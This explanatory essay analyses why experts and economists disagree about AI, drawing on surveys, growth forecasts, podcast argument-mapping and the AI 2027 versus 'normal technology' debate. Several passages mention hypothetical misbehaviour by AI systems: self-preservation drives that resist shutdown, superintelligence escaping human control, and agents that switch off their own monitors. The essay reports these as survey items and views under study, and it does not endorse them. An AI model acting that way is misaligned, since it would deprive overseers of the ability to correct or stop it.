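Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, read the same test results and agree that AI will be able to do 60 percent of office tasks by 2035. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Link | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: office tasks AI can do in tests | 60% | 60% |
| Autonomy: share of those it can do reliably with nobody checking | 90% | 30% |
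| Adoption: share of those that employers hand over | 80% | 25% |
| *Office work that AI does alone* | *43%* | *4.5%* |
| Economic effect: extra output for each percent of office work handed over | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| *Total rise in output* | *22%* | *0.9%* |
| Power | Moves to the companies that own the AI | Stays with the people who supervise it |

Ana and Ben never differ by much more than a factor of three on any single link, but her forecast for output is 24 times his. They agree about the test results, though each may suspect the other of not following the news.

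A better model won't settle the argument between Ana and Ben. If it raises capability to 80 percent in both forecasts, AI does 58 percent of office work in Ana's and 6 percent in Ben's, and the ratio between them stays the same. They would learn more from a study of how often AI agents finish a week's work without supervision. In practice the links aren't fully separate, because a more capable model is often more reliable, and then Ben should raise his figure for autonomy too.

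How much AI produces doesn't by itself determine how much power it has. A third forecaster could accept all of Ben's economic figures and still be alarmed if the 4.5 percent included choosing military targets. AI can also do harm without passing through every link, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### Tools and agents in a survey of experts

The question of whether AI is a tool or an agent bears most directly on autonomy. Field (2025) put it to 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety work from 42 interviews that another researcher had conducted with AI experts, then turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three of the statements concern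 goals, shutdown and self-preservation.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

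The professions barely differ on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves. They differ far more on whether people could switch such systems off, which safety researchers strongly doubt. This suggests that the professions disagree more about whether people can manage AI than about what it will be like.

However, probably only seven safety researchers answered these questions, since they made up 9.3 percent of respondents and every average Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths. If two or three of them had rated self-preservation one point lower, their average would have matched the academics'. The gap on shutdown is much too large for a few such changes to close. But most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also supported Field's work.

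Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent responded. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to answer, which would make experts as a whole look more worried than they are.

Field concludes that experts fall into two outlooks, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". This conclusion is based on correlations between answers, with two statements linked if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. For example, people who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would work. But Field grouped the statements, not the respondents. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other, so many people may combine views from both groups of statements.

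Forty-three percent of respondents agreed with the tool outlook that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and 77 percent agreed with the agent outlook that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. Those shares add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be smaller than people say and still deserve attention.

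Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come before the reading. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found no clear change in their answers. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that information alone would lead the experts to agree.

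### What economists expect from powerful AI

Economists can agree about AI's capabilities and still disagree about their effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and took about eight hours on average.

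Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, which were slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI does better than people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, can write a prize-winning book and negotiate the contract for it, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could match a person's cost and reliability. The scenarios didn't specify how widely people would adopt AI, so each forecaster had to estimate how much they would use these abilities.

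Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and half gave it 10 percent or less. The table shows each group's median forecast for yearly growth in American GDP, averaged over five years.

| Group | Late 2020s | Late 2020s, if progress is rapid | Late 2040s | Late 2040s, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
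| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if machines outperform people at most work, the median economist expects growth like America's after the Second World War. But economists expect a large effect on employment in that case. The share of adults who work or look for work would fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and AI would account for roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs.

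The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to write about AI making scientific breakthroughs, while economists explaining why growth would stay modest wrote about slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

### How much of the disagreement is about capability

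Tom Cunningham, who reviewed forecasts of AI and growth in 2025, concluded that people disagree about the future of AI and not about economics. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing up the spread in economists' forecasts for 2030:

- About 84 percent of it came from each economist's own uncertainty.
- About 16 percent came from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress.
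- Only 0.3 percent came from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

Economists' disagreement about AI's effects counted for about fifty times as much as their disagreement about its capability, but both were small compared with their uncertainty about their own forecasts.

The capability figure is so low partly because economists think capability has little effect on growth. A fairly sceptical economist gave rapid progress a 7 percent chance, and a fairly confident one gave it 20 percent. If rapid progress adds 0.8 percentage points to growth, that difference changes the overall forecast by only about 0.1 points. By contrast, the middle half of economists' forecasts for growth under rapid progress ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

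Capability matters much more to people who expect it to have large effects, as one of the paper's invented examples shows. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. Overall, A forecasts 4.4 percent and B forecasts 2.76 percent. If B adopted A's 40 percent chance and changed nothing else, B's forecast would rise to 3.84 percent, closing about two thirds of the gap.

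Cunningham could therefore be right about the public argument, in which some people expect explosive growth, even though he is wrong about this group of economists. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may have missed the most extreme views. They also note that two people who imagine "rapid" progress may have different machines in mind, so some of the disagreement they attribute to economics may be about capability.

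A second survey supports their main point. In February 2026 they put a shorter version of the questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts every month. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main study, but still expected growth of 2.5 percent. These percentages need careful reading. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that an earlier survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario rather than how likely each scenario was, and the organisers corrected their wording.

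Shenk traces the range of published growth forecasts to disagreements about whether AI can do hard tasks such as diagnosing a patient, whether regulation and liability will hold it back, and whether it can automate research. He proposes evidence that could settle each. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' pay holds up, AI is taking over only the easy tasks, as Acemoglu expects. If the pay gaps between occupations shrink quickly as AI spreads, it is probably starting to do the hard ones too. In May 2026 Shenk thought the evidence favoured the sceptics, since fewer than 10 percent of firms in most American industries were using AI and patents per researcher hadn't jumped. Most of AI's best results in mathematics came after that, so his verdict on research most needs updating.

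### Arguments taken apart premise by premise

Surveys record people's conclusions better than their reasons. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for those reasons in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show. They used language models to break each guest's arguments about AI into premises and label every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and searched for contradictory premises. If settling one contradiction would also remove another, only the first counted as a root of the disagreement.

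On existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, 40 percent of the roots of disagreement were about cause and effect, 26 percent were about forecasts, 19 percent about current facts and 11 percent about values. On jobs, 48 percent were about forecasts and 38 percent about cause and effect.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about the risk from AI. LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. He expects AI to improve gradually and each person's own AI assistant to block hostile AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can keep a superintelligent machine under control forever. He replies that a defence has to work every time if a single failure could be fatal.

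Values matter more in some other arguments. The investor Ray Dalio and OpenAI's Sam Altman agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread without government help, which is partly a factual question, and about what society owes the people who lose out even if most people gain. Eugenia Kuyda thinks conversational AI companions can reduce loneliness and cites measured improvements. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the measurements but prefers real human contact, so more data of the same kind wouldn't change his mind.

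Definitions account for only about 4 percent of the roots of disagreement about existential risk. If that is right, agreeing on what "agent" means would settle very little. The dispute over tools and agents does appear in these interviews, but as a disagreement about causes. The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals that leave no room for people. Some optimists replied that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals, because people design it. Experiments can help settle whether training produces drives that nobody intended, and OpenAI's incident reports already provide some relevant evidence.

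Koçak and colleagues studied the guests of one podcast, whom its host chose. About three quarters of the conclusions also rested on at least one unstated premise, which the models had to fill in. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This supports the extraction but doesn't test how well the models matched opposing premises. An earlier project, in which opposing experts argued for months, also found that they differed mostly over causes and forecasts, and that few of them moved much closer together.

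### Why strong AGI divides the two camps

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where participants tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none, so Carlini drafted the essay that the two camps published together in Asterisk.

The camps agree on why strong AGI would differ from earlier AI. When a machine takes over one task today, people can move to another, and the tasks that remain limit how fast everything else can go. Strong AGI would by definition learn the new tasks at least as well as people, leaving people no other tasks to move to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if such a system is developed and deployed within the next decade, which is a clearer test than any in their original essay.

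They don't expect it to happen, because they think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models bigger. In their view, an AI system would have to learn from long use in the real world. *AI 2027* predicts that AI companies will automate their own research first and get strong AGI from that. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo's middle estimate for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

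In *AI 2027*, capability comes first and adoption follows. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the last stretch of capability depends on adoption, so whatever slows adoption in hospitals and law firms also slows the technology's development.

Both camps want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that understand the technology. They also think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, though they disagree about whether other controls would be enough for strong AGI.

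### What 2026 did to the shared predictions

The essay also contains predictions that people can already check.

| Shared prediction from 2025 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could beat human experts on all the main capability tests by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI will not work alone for long periods before strong AGI | In doubt |
| AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, in 2029 | Still failing at some |
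| AI will probably not discover new science independently by early 2029 | Wrong, if mathematics counts as science |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open, but one camp has changed its forecasts |

According to Todd's figures, AI has nearly mastered FrontierMath. Agents now work for hours at a time, but OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the longer research tasks. It's unclear whether this counts as working alone "for long periods", because the essay doesn't define the phrase. The prediction about errands seems to hold for now, since even the best agents are still unreliable at them.

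The prediction about new science has been the least accurate. AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, more than two years before the date in the essay. A defender could answer that these systems weren't independent, because people often chose the problems. But supervisors often choose problems for their doctoral students too, and the students still get credit for the proofs. The defence is stronger for laboratory science, where somebody has to run the experiments.

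Other experts were also too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier-Stokes problem, in 2026.

The opposing camps' agreement on this prediction was weaker evidence for it than it seemed, because both had studied much the same models in mid-2025.

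The mistake supports the general view in *AI 2027* that capabilities are advancing quickly. It does less to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about learning from the real world, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for anyone to use it. A run of discoveries in experimental biology, with AI choosing the experiments, would be stronger evidence against their argument.

The two sides no longer clearly share the prediction about strong AGI, because Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Strong AGI is a broader standard, since software could replace all of a company's AI researchers and still be unable to run a hotel. But *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will quickly lead to AI that can do everything else, so Lifland and colleagues can hardly be as confident about 2029 as they were.

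Narayanan and Kapoor's own prediction, that AI won't clearly outdo trained people at forecasting, also looks less certain than it did in 2025. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by July AI agents were statistically level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Its author, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete. He changed his mind partly because the models had begun to solve important mathematical problems.

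Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that by November, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Experts still thought the AI forecasters were worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI still doesn't have the clear lead that Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out, but the human lead that made their prediction look safe is gone.

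### Whether there is a middle position

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide, published in AI as Normal Technology, that it is surprisingly hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. They regard both as whole worldviews, each with its own account of how technology changes society, and warn that combining pieces of each may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

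Some combinations of views are inconsistent. Nobody can sensibly believe both that AI will do every job better and more cheaply than people, including jobs that don't exist yet, and that displaced workers will always find other work that machines can't do. Averaging the two views can also mislead. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to growth of 2 percent and a 50 percent chance to growth of 20 percent. The average is 11 percent, but this person doesn't expect that rate in either case, and a government that planned for it would be badly prepared for both.

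That person is undecided between two worlds, which is different from expecting a world in between. Both attitudes are reasonable and common. In spring 2026 the LEAP organisers asked experts how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity, 24 percent about as much as agriculture, and 11 percent about as much as the rise of humans.

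The Chicago study suggests that most economists are individually undecided, rather than split into two opposed camps whose views average out. The middle half gave the moderate scenario a chance of about 32 to 65 percent, which leaves substantial probability for the other scenarios. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* defends a "third way" of being optimistic about AI's effect on growth without being very confident. It argues that treating explosive growth as either impossible or nearly certain is hard to justify.

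Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument about slow adoption shares little beyond a few basic premises with their argument about controlling AI, so a person can consistently accept one and doubt the other. Someone who expects slow growth but worries about agents that switch off their own monitors holds such a middle position.

A reader of the joint essay described another case, in which AI does 60 to 70 percent of the tasks in AI research by 2027, including most of the programming and debugging, while people still supply the new ideas. Research speeds up but doesn't accelerate out of control, because it has to wait for people. Hospitals and governments can go on adopting AI at their usual pace. The reader asked the *AI 2027* authors whether that would still count as normal technology. The example is consistent, and it is closer to the AI companies of late 2026 than the joint essay's picture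 is, in which AI mostly works as a tool.
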